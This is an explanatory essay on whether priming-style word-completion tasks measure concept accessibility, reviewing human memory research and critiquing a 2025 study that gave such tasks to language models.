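# Whether priming-style completion tasks measure concept accessibility in language models

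## What are priming and concept accessibility?

Priming is the effect that encountering one thing has on how a person responds to something else soon afterward. Psychologists use it to study how memory works, and one of their simplest tools is the word completion task, which gives some letters of a word and leaves the rest blank. Suppose people read a short story in which someone eats an apple, and are then asked to complete A P _ _ _ with the first word that comes to mind. APPLE fits, but so do APPLY, APRON and APART. If they write APPLE more often than people who read a story about a train, psychologists commonly infer that the apple story left the concept apple more active in their minds.

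Researchers have begun to give such items to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to interpret the answers in the same way. When APPLE turns up more often, they infer that the concept apple is more active inside the person or the program. That inference can be false even if the count is accurate.

The prime is the word, sentence or passage that people see first, such as the story. The target is the word whose production the researcher then measures, such as APPLE, and the test item is the incomplete word. The baseline completion rate is the share of people who write APPLE without having read any story. The priming effect is the change that the prime causes in this rate, compared with an unrelated prime or none. If 20% of people write APPLE without the story and 35% do after reading it, the effect is 15 percentage points. Test items are either stems, which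 give the first letters, or fragments, which give scattered letters (_ P P _ E). Arnould's thesaurus entry *word-stem completion task* describes the usual stem version, in which people see the first three letters of a word and give the first completion that occurs to them. They are given no hint that they have seen the answer before. Part of the debate over the task's validity is whether people really answer this way, without trying to recall what they read.

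### Lexical decision and spreading activation

*Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (Meyer and Schvaneveldt, 1971) is the classic demonstration of semantic priming, the priming effect of a word related in meaning to the target. It used a lexical decision task instead of a completion task. Twelve high school students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were common associates, such as BREAD above BUTTER or NURSE above DOCTOR. Meyer and Schvaneveldt made the unassociated pairs by swapping partners, as in BREAD above DOCTOR and NURSE above BUTTER. The same words therefore appeared in both conditions, so differences in length or familiarity could not explain a difference in speed.

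Students took an average of 855 milliseconds to say "yes" to associated pairs and 940 to unassociated ones. The average difference was 85 milliseconds, and it was more than 30 for 11 of the 12 students. A second group of 12 judged whether the two strings were the same kind, both words or both nonwords, and they responded 117 milliseconds faster when the words were associated. In the terms above, the top word is the prime and the bottom word is the target. Both words were on the screen together in the 1971 experiment, so a student could glance back up at the prime, whereas later accounts tend to describe the prime as coming before the target.

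The standard explanation is spreading activation, which Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed in an influential form in 1975. They described memory as a network in which each concept is a node linked to related nodes. Reading BREAD activates its node, and activation spreads along the links to BUTTER, weakening gradually with distance from the original concept, as Koriat (1981) summarises the idea. Because BUTTER is already partly active, the reader needs less evidence to recognise it. On this account, the story leaves some activation at apple, so APPLE is already more active than APRON when the reader sees the letters A P and begins to search for a word.

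People can also respond faster to a target because they anticipate it. *Semantic Priming in GPT*, by Colombi and Strapparava, traces the distinction between automatic and controlled priming to James Neely's 1977 work. Automatic priming is fast and unconscious, and appears when the target closely follows the prime. In controlled priming, people have more time and use the prime to anticipate what is coming. Only automatic priming fits the idea that activation spreads passively through a network.

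Meyer and Schvaneveldt were more cautious than the textbooks that followed them. They offered a "spread of excitation" as one possible explanation. Another was that retrieval from memory resembles reading a magnetic tape or disk, where only one location can be read at a time and moving to a distant location takes longer than moving to a near one. On this second model, BUTTER is quick after BREAD because the search starts close by, and BUTTER is not activated before the search reaches it. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right, and they pointed out that the effect could occur even if the students had not retrieved the words' meanings. An 85-millisecond advantage is good evidence that the first word affected how the students processed the second, but much weaker evidence about the state of the second concept before they reached the second word.

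### Availability and accessibility

Memory researchers had by then already distinguished availability, which is whether information is present in memory at all, from accessibility, which is whether it comes into use under current conditions. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that someone can't recall but later remembers, or recognises at once in a list. The name was therefore available even when the person couldn't recall it.

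The distinction is based on an experiment in Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played lists of nouns to high school students around Toronto and analysed the answers of 929 of them. A category name introduced each noun or small group of nouns, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote down what they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half had the category names printed on their sheets. Both halves had heard the lists under the same conditions, so on average they must have had the same words in memory. Yet on the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, students with the category names recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16, a difference of 126%. When the students without category names later received them, they recalled more words on every list but one.

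A category name can prompt a correct guess, and Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this. On one list where the names helped only a little, students given the names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words. Based on norms for what people say when they hear a category name, those extra words would be expected to include about 0.16 correct guesses. The actual gain in correct words was more than ten times that. In a word completion task, the baseline completion rate also serves as a check for guessing.

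Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that accessibility depends on retrieval cues as well as on what is stored, so we can't infer what is available in memory from what is accessible. Writing APRON in a completion task doesn't show that a reader lacks the concept apple. Similarly, we can't conclude much from a person's failure to recall "cannon" until we know which cues they had.

Social psychologists used the term accessibility for a somewhat different purpose, to explain how people interpret ambiguous behaviour. In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977), participants were unobtrusively exposed to trait words such as "reckless" or "persistent" and then read a description of a man named Donald. Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the experiment, gives the example of Donald's bungee jumping. Readers who saw "adventurous"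 in the earlier memory task are predicted to be more likely to call it adventurous, and those who saw "reckless" to call it reckless. Some of the traits did not fit the description, so the experiment could separate a concept's accessibility from its applicability, meaning its overlap with what the person is judging.

E. Tory Higgins, the first of the three, later explained with Eitam in *Motivation in Mental Accessibility* that accessibility originally meant how easily outside stimulation could activate a mental representation, that is, how much stimulation it would take to move it from a latent state to an active one. Accessibility in this sense is a disposition, so a concept can be accessible while inactive, much as dry wood is easy to light without being on fire. Higgins and Brendl (1995), in *Accessibility and Applicability*, studied people who differed in how readily they generally use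 the concept "conceited", whether or not they have been primed. Such chronic accessibility is easier to understand as a low threshold than as constant activity.

Other writers use the word for the activity itself. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, describes the earliest explanations of trait priming as having two steps: spreading activation excites some representations, and the person then uses these "excited, or accessible" representations to interpret what comes next. Here a concept counts as accessible because something has already stirred it. (Molden wrote while several well-known priming results were failing to replicate. The doubts concerned particular findings, many of them about primes that supposedly change people's behaviour, and hardly anyone disputed that incidental exposure can prime later responses in general.)

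"Apple is accessible" can mean that the concept is already active before the cue arrives, or that the cue retrieves it easily. After someone reads the apple story, the concept may stay active until the letters A P appear. Or it may no longer be active, and the letters may set off a search through recently read words in which "apple" is the best match. Either way, the reader writes APPLE more often than someone who read about a train. Concept accessibility in the broad sense is how readily an available concept comes into use given the cues present. It covers both cases, so a completion rate can be a fair measure of it without showing which one occurred.

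Using a different test item helps only a little. If the story also makes people quicker to recognise ORANGE as a word, a search for words beginning with AP cannot be the reason, but ORANGE is itself a cue and may trigger retrieval. Settling the matter would require observing the system before any cue arrives. Eitam and Higgins distinguish latent, stimulated and active states of a representation, and argue that a prime can stimulate a representation without making it available to thought and action. If they are right, a missing priming effect would not prove that the prime left the concept unaffected.

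### What a language model computes

A GPT-style language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Colombi and Strapparava write this as P(w_t | w_1, w_2, ..., w_{t−1}), the probability of the word at position t given all the words before it. To produce text, the software around the model selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The starting text is called the prompt, and in a priming experiment it contains both the prime and the test item. A short word such as APPLE may be a single token, while A P _ _ _ is split into several quite different ones. The model therefore has to have learned that the letters match the word, which is obvious to a human reader.

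The model uses the earlier text through attention, a mechanism that has little to do with attention in psychology. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and the weights depend on how the content of those positions relates to the content of the current one. The model repeats this operation across its layers. When the model processes A P _ _ _, it can therefore draw directly on the position where the story mentioned an apple, even hundreds of tokens earlier. A person who has put the story away must rely on memory, and over a few seconds that is largely working memory, which has a small capacity.

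While it does all this, the model computes long lists of numbers at every position, called its internal activations. The term is easily confused with activation in spreading activation theory, where a concept is more or less active. A model has internal activations at every position whatever the text is about, and it takes further work to establish whether any of them represent apples. In a GPT-style model, the activations computed over the story do not depend on anything that comes later, so a researcher can examine them as they stood before the test item, an option psychologists lack. The claim that apple was already active in the model is about these activations, and completions are only indirect evidence for it.

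The kind of model tested also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues A P _ _ _ as the beginning of a document. An instruct model is further trained to follow instructions, so it treats the same item as a request to answer well, which is not quite the same as giving the first word that comes to mind.

### Measuring priming without reaction times

Meyer and Schvaneveldt's measure, response time, has no counterpart in a language model. The model performs roughly the same operations for each token, however predictable the token is, and the time this takes depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text. Models that write out reasoning before they answer spend longer on some questions, but the extra time mainly reflects how many tokens they write. Researchers therefore count how often the model produces the target or read off the probability it assigns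 to the target.

With probabilities, the basic priming score is

log P(target | related prime) − log P(target | unrelated prime).

Suppose a model gives APPLE a probability of 0.60 after the apple story and 0.15 after the train story. The natural logarithms are about −0.51 and −1.90, so the score is 1.39. A positive score means that the related prime made the target more probable, zero means no difference, and a negative score means less probable. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and 1.39 is the logarithm of 4, so APPLE was four times as probable after the apple story as after the train story. Logarithms are also convenient when a word consists of several tokens, because the tokens' probabilities multiply but their log-probabilities add.

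Colombi and Strapparava made this comparison with GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. They gave the model a single word and then a sentence with a gap, such as "The Ferrari finished six places ... the Mercedes", where the target was "above". The first word was "below" in one condition and "postage" in the other. Since the target and the sentence stayed the same, only the prime could account for a difference, as with the swapped pairs in 1971. They built 250 such contrasts, but OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities only for the predicted token and the 15 most likely alternatives, and in 201 of the 500 trials they could not recover a value for the target. One of their two analyses filled these gaps with estimates, assuming that the values were missing more or less at random. That assumption is doubtful, because the missing targets are the ones to which the model gave a low probability.

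The score can also show a priming effect when the production rate shows none. If APPLE has a probability of 0.06 after the apple story and 0.015 after the train story, the ratio is again 4 and the score again 1.39. But if the model gives APPLY a probability of 0.50 after both stories and always outputs its most probable word, it will not write APPLE after either one, so its completions will show no priming effect.

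## What does word completion measure in people?

Word completion became a standard memory test through research on amnesia. Warrington and Weiskrantz (1970), in *Amnesic syndrome*, showed lists of words to patients with severe memory loss. The patients were poor at recalling or recognising the words later, but when they saw part of each word and had to complete it, they did about as well as people with normal memory. The partial words helped them more than they would help someone who had never seen the list, so the words must have left some trace in the patients' memory.

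Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, found a related split between priming and recognition in 24 people without amnesia. Each person studied 96 words for five seconds each. The researchers tested half of these words an hour later and the other half after a week, mixed each time with new words. People had to judge whether each word had been on the list, and to complete fragments such as A _ _ A _ _ I N, which only ASSASSIN fits. They completed about 31% of the fragments of new words and 46% of the fragments of studied words. This priming effect of 15 percentage points was as large after a week as after an hour. Recognition got much worse over the same week. People said "yes" to 78% of the studied words and 23% of the new ones after an hour, and to 58% and 33% after a week.

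Completion and recognition were also unrelated word by word. When the recognition test came first, an hour after study, people went on to complete 65% of the studied words they had recognised and 63% of those they had not. (Both figures exceed 46% because the recognition test had just shown them the whole words again.)

Tulving and colleagues noticed that an effect that doesn't shrink in a week is hard to explain as spreading activation, which is a temporary state in a network of concepts. They suspected some other, little understood memory system. Nobody who completes a fragment as ASSASSIN on the seventh day has had the concept active all week. More plausibly, reading the word once made it easier to reconstruct from its letters.

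### Baselines and norms

Each of the 1982 fragments had only one solution, so the completion rate measured how often people could find that word. The fragment A P _ _ _ has several solutions, so its completion rate measures how often people give the target rather than another word that fits. That rate depends on the other words as well as on the target. Neither rate means much without a baseline.

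Researchers have to measure the baseline completion rate in people because it is hard to predict from the properties of the words. In *Unprimed Stem Completion is Only Moderately Predicted by Word Frequency and Length* (1997), 160 students completed 914 three-letter stems and gave more than 12,000 different responses. The relation between a word's frequency and how often students wrote it varied greatly from stem to stem, so common words were not reliably the usual answers. Published norms like these let researchers choose test items whose targets people sometimes, but not always, produce without priming.

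The size of the priming effect also depends on the target. In *Word Frequency Effects on Recall, Recognition, and Word Fragment Completion Tests*, MacLeod and Kampe (1996) found substantially more priming in fragment completion for rare words than for common ones. If one story raised the rate of APRON completions by 20 points and another raised the rate of APPLE completions by 10, we could not conclude that the first story had made its concept more accessible, because APRON is the rarer word. It is safer to keep the target the same and change only the prime, as Meyer and Schvaneveldt did with their swapped pairs.

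### Deliberate recall

People who notice that the fragments fit words from an earlier list can start searching their memory for that list, which turns the task into a recall test with letters as hints. Tulving and colleagues told their participants that some of the words came from the list and gave them 20 minutes for each set of 48 fragments, which was plenty of time to search.

Word completion results depend heavily on how people understand the instructions. Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984) gave amnesic patients and controls three-letter stems such as MOT. The patients matched the controls when asked to write the first word that came to mind, but did worse when asked to use the stem to remember a word from the list they had studied. In *Activation Makes Words More Accessible, but Not Necessarily More Retrievable*, Graf and Mandler (1984) varied the instructions for healthy adults. During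 study, some had thought about the words' meanings and others had attended to features such as their letters. Thinking about meaning improved recall from the stems but made little difference when people wrote the first word that came to mind.

These results are good evidence that people can do the task without deliberate recall, but weaker evidence that they did so in any particular experiment. According to *Word Stems as Cues in Recall and Completion Tasks* (1986), trying to learn the words and rehearsing them for longer improved recall but not priming, which suggests two processes. But performance on the recall and completion tasks was strongly related, unlike the completion and recognition scores from 1982, so the processes probably overlap.

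The risk seems greater when the effect depends on a link between two words. In Graf and Schacter (1985), people studied unrelated pairs such as WINDOW–REASON, then completed REA with REASON more often when it appeared beside WINDOW than beside a different word. Later experiments found this effect only in people who had noticed that the test items came from the study list, whereas priming for single words was equally large whether or not people had noticed.

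Larry Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure, introduced in 1991, tries to measure the two influences instead of hoping that one is absent. It uses two sets of instructions. In the inclusion condition, people complete the stem with a studied word if they can remember one, and otherwise with the first word that comes to mind. In the exclusion condition, they must avoid studied words. Let R be the probability that a person consciously recollects the target, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. If the two are independent, then

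inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R).

In the exclusion condition, people write the studied word only when it comes to mind and they fail to recollect having studied it. Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R, the probability of recollection. Dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − R gives A, the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. Suppose people write APPLE 60% of the time under inclusion and 25% under exclusion. R is 0.35, and A is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38. If the baseline completion rate is 20%, studying the word has an automatic influence of about 18 points. If the baseline is 38%, there is no automatic influence, and recollection explains the whole difference from baseline.

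The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Joordens and Merikle (1993) proposed instead that every word people recollect would also have come to mind automatically. The inclusion rate then equals A, so the same data give an A of 0.60 instead of 0.38. The two rates alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right. Cornell (2001), in *Identifying Separable Components of Automatic and Recollective Memory Associations*, found that studying words more times raised both the recollective and automatic estimates, but this doesn't help much because it could happen whether or not the processes are independent.

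### The form of a word and its meaning

A completion may reflect memory for what a word looks like, even when people aren't trying to recall anything. Researchers usually test this by changing the word's form between study and test. In *Effects of varying modality, surface features, and retention interval on priming*, Roediger and Blaxton had people either see or hear a list of words and then complete written fragments such as -YS-E-Y (MYSTERY). Both seeing and hearing the words produced priming, but seeing them produced more. Whether words were typed or hand-printed also affected priming, even though this doesn't change their meaning.

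Pictures are a sharper test because a picture of an apple brings the concept to mind without showing any letters. In *Direct Comparison of Two Implicit Memory Tests*, Roediger, Weldon and colleagues found less priming from pictures than from words on both stems and fragments. Pictures produced more priming when people imagined the pictures' names than when they rated the pictures for pleasantness. Paying attention to a studied word's meaning rather than its surface brought no extra priming. If these tasks mainly measured how active a concept was, we would expect pictures to prime at least as much as words, and attention to meaning to increase priming.

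Some of the effect goes beyond visual form, since people who only heard the words still showed some priming. Postle and Corkin (1999), in *Manipulation of familiarity reveals a necessary lexical component*, found that stem completion priming was impaired for unfamiliar words, while priming in a perceptual identification task was intact. They concluded that stem completion changes something in people's existing knowledge of words. But that knowledge includes spelling and sound, so the result does not establish that meaning was involved.

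Most of these experiments used lists of single words. When people read the words in connected text, the priming often disappears, so a reader who fully understands the apple story may be no more likely to write APPLE afterward. Lee describes the usual explanation in *Incidental text priming without reinstatement of context*. Context leads readers to rely less on the visual details of each word, and those details help them complete the fragment later. Some experiments have still found priming from text.

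Most of the classic evidence on word completion comes from repetition priming, in which people have already encountered the target word. To study the concept, a researcher should leave the target out of the prime, for instance by telling a story about orchards and cider that never mentions an apple. McDermott (1997) showed that this kind of semantic priming is possible on such tests, using words associated with the target.

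### From completions to active concepts

Social psychologists use the semantic version of the task to find out what is on people's minds. They usually score a category of answers rather than a single target. *A framework for developing word fragment completion tasks* (Koopman, Howe and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments in which people who heard songs with violent lyrics produced more aggressive words, as well as experiments on prejudice and stereotypes. The researchers who later applied the task to language models, in a study of verb aspect, also relied on the semantic version.

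In one of the best-known word-completion studies, Gilbert and Hixon (1991) showed participants a video in which an assistant, either Asian or white, held up cards with word fragments such as RI_E and S_Y. People who saw the Asian assistant gave more completions that fit a stereotype of Asians, such as RICE and SHY, unless they had to keep an eight-digit number in mind. Gilbert and Hixon concluded that seeing a member of a group does not automatically activate the stereotype. However, participants given the number also had to remember it while completing the fragments. Remembering it may have prevented the stereotype from becoming active, or it may have kept an active stereotype from influencing the search for a word, and both would produce the same completion counts.

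Scores are similarly hard to interpret in studies of death-thought accessibility. These studies use fragments such as COFF_ _ and SK_LL, which people can complete as COFFIN or COFFEE and SKULL or SKILL. Greenberg and colleagues (1994) found that people who had been thinking about their own death gave more death-related answers if they first did a distracting task than if they answered immediately. If activation simply faded, the reverse would happen. The researchers proposed that people at first suppress thoughts of death, which return when the suppression stops. They may well be right, but then a low score can mean either that nothing has brought death to mind or that the person is suppressing thoughts of it.

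Other researchers want to compare people instead of primes. Tiggemann and colleagues (2004), for example, developed a stem completion task to assess how people process information about appearance. A test of individuals has to be reliable, meaning that the same person should get a similar score on another occasion, which is difficult with few items. If someone has a 50% chance of giving a target answer to each of five independent items, their score will have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points from chance alone. With 15 items, it is about 13. Averaging over many participants reduces this noise when a researcher compares two groups, but it doesn't make any one person's score more precise.

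Koopman and colleagues recommend 12 to 15 fragments per concept, more than the five used in some earlier studies of stereotypes. They point out that people leave many items blank, particularly if the instructions tell them to skip any that don't bring a word to mind at once. In one study, participants completed 75% of the fragments, and 38% of their responses were target words. Because of the blanks, Koopman and colleagues prefer to divide the number of target words by the number of completed items. Four target words then give a score of 80% if someone completed five items, but 40% if they completed ten.

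They also recommend keeping only fragments that people complete with a target word 25% to 75% of the time in a neutral condition, because more extreme items limit how strongly items can correlate. An item that nine people in ten complete with a target word cannot correlate above 0.33 with one that half of them complete that way, even if both measure the same thing. Filler items are useful because answers can prime each other. A person who has just written HAPPY may complete J _ _ as JOY for that reason alone. Respondents should answer quickly, because those who work through the possibilities are showing their vocabulary rather than which concepts are accessible.

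Koopman and colleagues advise checking reliability by giving the test twice, five or six weeks apart if it measures a stable trait. They note that many developers of such measures do not discuss reliability. To show that a test is valid, researchers need evidence that its scores change when an experimenter primes the concept, correlate with other measures of that concept, and are unrelated to measures of something else. The framework is sensible, but it is guidance rather than a new test of whether the method works, and much of the supporting evidence comes from measures that co-author Russell Johnson helped develop. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that verbal ability also affects the scores and that no measure captures only one process.

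### Activation in advance or a combined cue

Suppose a task avoids all of these problems and a related prime still changes the response. Psychologists disagree about why. On the spreading activation account, the prime raises the target's activation before the target arrives. Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, give the version used in ACT-R, a long-standing computational theory of human cognition. Leaving out some detail, the activation of item i in memory is

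A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji + noise.

B_i is the item's base level, which is higher for words that a person has used often or recently. Each item j that the person has in mind adds an amount that depends on its weight W_j and the strength of its association with i. In the standard version, that strength is S − log(fan_j), where S is a constant and fan_j is the number of items that share the relevant attribute with j, including j itself. If SNOW and SKI are the only winter words in memory and S is 2, SNOW adds 2 − log 2, or 1.31, to SKI's activation at a weight of 1. A third winter word reduces this to 0.90 because the same activation is spread over more items. Higher activation makes retrieval faster and more likely to succeed.

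Ratcliff and McKoon (1988), in *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory*, argued that nothing has to spread. On their account, the prime and the target combine into a compound cue when the target appears, and the person's memory system compares this cue with everything in memory. A better match produces a faster response. One way to calculate the match is

F = Σ_k S(prime, k)^w × S(target, k)^(1 − w),

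where S is the strength of the link between a cue and item k in memory, and w is the weight of the prime. Suppose memory contains only BREAD, BUTTER, DOCTOR and NURSE. Each word has a strength of 1 to itself, 0.64 to its associate and 0.04 to the others, and the prime and target have equal weight. For BUTTER after BREAD, the four items contribute 0.8, 0.8, 0.04 and 0.04, a total of 1.68. For BUTTER after DOCTOR they contribute 0.16, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.16, a total of 0.72. The match is more than twice as good after BREAD, although the state of BUTTER in memory was the same in both cases until BUTTER appeared. (The arrangement has an obvious parallel in a language model's attention.)

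Mediated priming is the best evidence for spreading activation. LION can speed up responses to STRIPES, apparently because activation passes through TIGER. The compound-cue account has no obvious way to explain this, because TIGER is never presented. McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) replied in *Spreading activation versus compound cue accounts of priming* that such pairs are directly but weakly related. They also argued that the data did not support the prediction that facilitation depends on the number and strength of the intervening links. Computer models have since continued to support the spreading account. Meghdadi and colleagues replaced ACT-R's hand-coded associations with similarities computed by language models. Their model predicted people's response times to individual words well, and did best with a penalty for words that have many associates. But they compared versions of spreading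 activation with each other, so the good fit isn't evidence against the compound-cue account.

The most useful evidence for the compound-cue account is backward priming, in which the association runs mainly from the target to the prime. Activation spreading forward from the prime should have little effect here, whereas a combined cue can work through a link in either direction. In lexical decision, though, retrospective matching could also explain the effect. If people notice after reading the second string that it is related to the first, they can be confident that it is a word, because experimenters almost never pair a word with a related nonword. This would speed up their answers without making the target easier to recognise.

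In *Using the letter decision task to examine semantic priming*, Heyman, De Deyne and Storms adapted fragment completion to exclude retrospective matching. Forty Dutch-speaking students saw words with one missing vowel, such as LETT_CE, and pressed the key for that vowel as fast as they could. Each fragment had only one solution, and noticing that lettuce is related to the previous word, tomato, doesn't help someone choose between U and A. For 76 targets, the estimated response time was 904 milliseconds after a related word and 944 after an unrelated one, so semantic priming occurs without retrospective matching. But the result fits both accounts of priming. TOMATO may have activated LETTUCE in advance, or TOMATO and LETT_CE together may have made a better cue for it. The strength of the backward association, from target to prime, also helped to predict response times. A compound cue explains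 this easily, but a forward spread of activation doesn't unless the links carry activation both ways.

A follow-up, *Using the speeded word fragment completion task to examine semantic priming* (Heyman, De Deyne and colleagues, 2014), compared a two-letter version of this task with lexical decision, using the same words. The average priming effect was similar in both tasks, but the same word pairs did not consistently show it. Common words such as WORK and MONEY showed strong priming in fragment completion and none in lexical decision. Effects for single pairs are noisy, so some disagreement is expected. But if a prime gave each related concept a fixed amount of activation and both tasks simply measured it, pairs with large effects in one task should tend to have large effects in the other.

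## What happened when language models were given a word-completion task?

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) brought word completion to language models in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*. They gave seven models short stories and items such as A P _ _ _ to complete, and treated how often a model wrote a word from the story as an indicator of concept accessibility. They wanted to know whether a sentence's grammar affects how long a model keeps an event in focus, as it seems to in human readers.

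### Open and closed events

"Rob was washing the dishes" presents the washing as under way and leaves open whether he finished, while "Rob washed the dishes" presents it as complete. Linguists call this difference grammatical aspect. The first form is imperfective and the second is perfective, though "open" and "closed" are easier to remember.

Events also differ in whether they have a natural endpoint. A walk to the park ends on arrival, while a walk in the park could go on indefinitely. Every key event in the experiment has an endpoint, as washing the dishes does. Storytellers normally put such events in the closed form, so the open form is unusual and can signal that something is about to happen.

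The experiment is based on the theory that readers keep an unfinished event in mind because it may still matter, while a finished event becomes less prominent in their minds. If the text mentions a loud noise a few sentences later, a reader who thinks Rob is still at the sink can readily explain it. Readers should therefore complete a fragment as DISHES more often after "was washing" than after "washed". Both versions contain the word "dishes", so both involve repetition priming, and the theory concerns only the difference between them.

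### The stories and the test items

The 16 stories come from earlier research on human readers by the linguist Andreas Schramm, a co-author. In the example de Langis and colleagues give, Rob and Alisha are sharing the housework. Rob washes the dishes, then Alisha waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. Several sentences describe her terrible day, and the story ends with "Suddenly there was a loud noise." Either Rob's activity or Alisha's could have caused the noise. The two versions of each story differ only in the verb form of the first event.

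The model received two incomplete words with each story. One could be completed with a word from the first event, and the other was a distractor. For example, Rob's story might have had D _ _ _ _ _ for DISHES. The prompt calls these items "word edges", meaning one or two starting letters followed by blanks. The model had to complete each one with the first valid word that came to mind, filling every blank and avoiding personal names. In the prompt's example, BR followed by five blanks allows BRACKET or BRUSHES but not BREAKAGE, which is one letter too long.

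The test item came either just after the first event or after the surprise ending. The researchers expected the unusual open form to put the event in focus at the early position, and the noise to bring an open event back to mind at the late position.

The researchers tested two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All seven models date from 2024, so the results are for an older generation. Because trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answer, the researchers wrote three versions of the instructions and combined each with ten layouts that varied details such as spacing, capitals and punctuation, giving 30 variants of every prompt. If each model saw each variant once, the experiment produced 13,440 responses.

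The printed prompt raises a timing problem because the model answers only after the whole template, which contains the first part of the story, a slot for a question, the rest of the story and a slot for a second question. If the researchers sent the template in that form, a model given the early test item had already processed the loud noise before answering. A person in the same condition would complete the word before reading on. For the model, the early and late conditions would then differ in where the incomplete word appeared, but hardly at all in how much text separated the event from the answer.

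The template also puts the incomplete words under the label "Question 1" and includes a notice that the model will have to answer a comprehension question about each story. A model could reasonably treat the letters as another question about the story and search the story for a word that fits. Psychologists would call this deliberate recall in people and try to exclude it. The instruction to work "as quickly as possible" discourages deliberate recall in people, but a model can't speed up in response to it.

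### Results that do not agree

The main text and the statistical appendix give different impressions of what happened.

| Comparison | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Late position against early | Target completions fall by 33% on average | 52% early, 39% late, a relative fall of 25% |
| Open form against closed | Models roughly match the human pattern near the event | 41% open, 49% closed |
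| Whether the gap between the forms shrinks with distance | It shrinks | p = .02, against a threshold of .01 |

The first disagreement may come from how the falls were averaged. The average of each model's percentage fall can differ from the percentage fall in the average rate. Suppose one model drops from 30% to 15% and another from 80% to 68%. The two falls are 50% and 15%, which average about 33%. But the average rate drops from 55% to 41.5%, a fall of about 25%. De Langis and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 33%, so this is only a possible explanation. Either way, both figures show that the models wrote the target less often at the late position.

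The second disagreement is more serious because it concerns the prediction the experiment was designed to test. According to the appendix, the models wrote the target less often after the open form than after the closed form, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The difference is highly significant (F = 92.4, p < .01).

The statistics in the appendix make it unlikely that the average over both positions hides a human-like pattern at the early one. In a balanced design like this one, effect sizes are roughly proportional to the square roots of their F values. The interaction, which is the change in the gap between the forms from one position to the other, has an F of 5.9, so it is about a quarter as large as the main difference between the forms. Since the average gap is 8 points, it must be about 10 points at one position and 6 at the other, with the closed form ahead at both.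 If the gap shrinks with distance, as the main text reports, the 10-point gap is at the early position, where the models are supposed to resemble people.

The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the labels "open" and "closed" in the appendix. The appendix seems to contain similar slips in its account of the other two experiments. In one, the models answered an open-ended question about what caused the surprise ending. The appendix describes the open form as scoring lower, but gives 35% for the open form and 17% for the closed one.

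In the other, the models read about an event such as Lena running down the stairs and judged whether "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" was true. In the main results, the models were correct on 88% and 89% of judgments about closed events, but on only 35% and 18% of judgments about open ones. The appendix gives average accuracies of 46% and 41%, which contradict the main results. These averages seem to be based on the number of "true" answers instead of correct ones. If the models answered "true" to "Lena downstairs" 64% of the time after the open form, and to "Lena not downstairs" 4% of the time after the closed form, counting "true" answers would give all four averages in the appendix to within a percentage point.

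So the appendix is not very reliable, and a swap is plausible. But it is not established, because the wording and the numbers in the word-completion analysis agree with each other. De Langis and colleagues give no completion rates in the abstract of the version published in July 2025, so the abstract does not resolve the conflict either. Checking the raw responses would resolve it.

Both possibilities are a problem for the conclusions. If the labels are correct, verb form affects the models' completions in the opposite direction from the one predicted for people. If they are swapped, the models favour the open event at both positions, and about 6 points of the 10-point gap remain at the end of the story, which would count against the claim that models tend not to maintain their focus on open events across a narrative. The evidence that the gap shrinks at all also falls short of the researchers'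 own threshold.

Even if the result went in the predicted direction, the reason would be uncertain. After reading that Lena was running down the stairs, people accepted "Lena not downstairs" as true 71% of the time, compared with 18% for the models. Models that mostly fail to treat the event as unfinished are unlikely to keep it in focus because it is unfinished. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be reacting to the open form because it is rare in stories. An unusual phrase could raise the completion rate of a nearby word even if the model infers nothing about whether the event is still going on.

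The very large F values also need to be interpreted with some caution. The statistical analysis allows the overall completion rate to differ between stories, but assumes that verb form has the same effect in each. It also has no term for the language model or the prompt variant, so it treats 30 responses by GPT-4o to rewordings of one prompt much like responses from 30 different readers. GPT-4o's responses are probably far more alike than those of different readers, which makes the p-values too small. The results may describe these 16 stories and seven models accurately, but they are weaker evidence about other stories or models.

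### The missing baseline

The experiment had no baseline in which the models completed D _ _ _ _ _ without Rob's story, so it is unclear how often they would have written DISHES anyway.

Suppose the models produced the target word 30% of the time with no story. Priming would then account for only 9 points of the 39% late rate and 22 points of the 52% early rate.

The proportional decline in priming also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 30%, priming falls from 22 points to 9, a drop of 59%. If it is 5%, priming falls from 47 points to 34, a drop of 28%. If it is 39%, the late test item shows no priming. The published rates are therefore compatible with the story's influence having mostly survived or having vanished.

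The 8-point difference between verb forms does not depend on the baseline. The open and closed versions used the same letters and the same target, so any tendency to write DISHES regardless of the story should affect both equally. The direction of the difference does depend on which number belongs to which version.

Comparisons between models need a baseline for each model. A model that writes DISHES half the time without the story will seem to have kept Rob's story in focus better than a model that usually writes DRIVER or DOCTOR. A model that is better at matching letters to words also has an advantage, since a completion with the wrong number of letters can't count as a hit.

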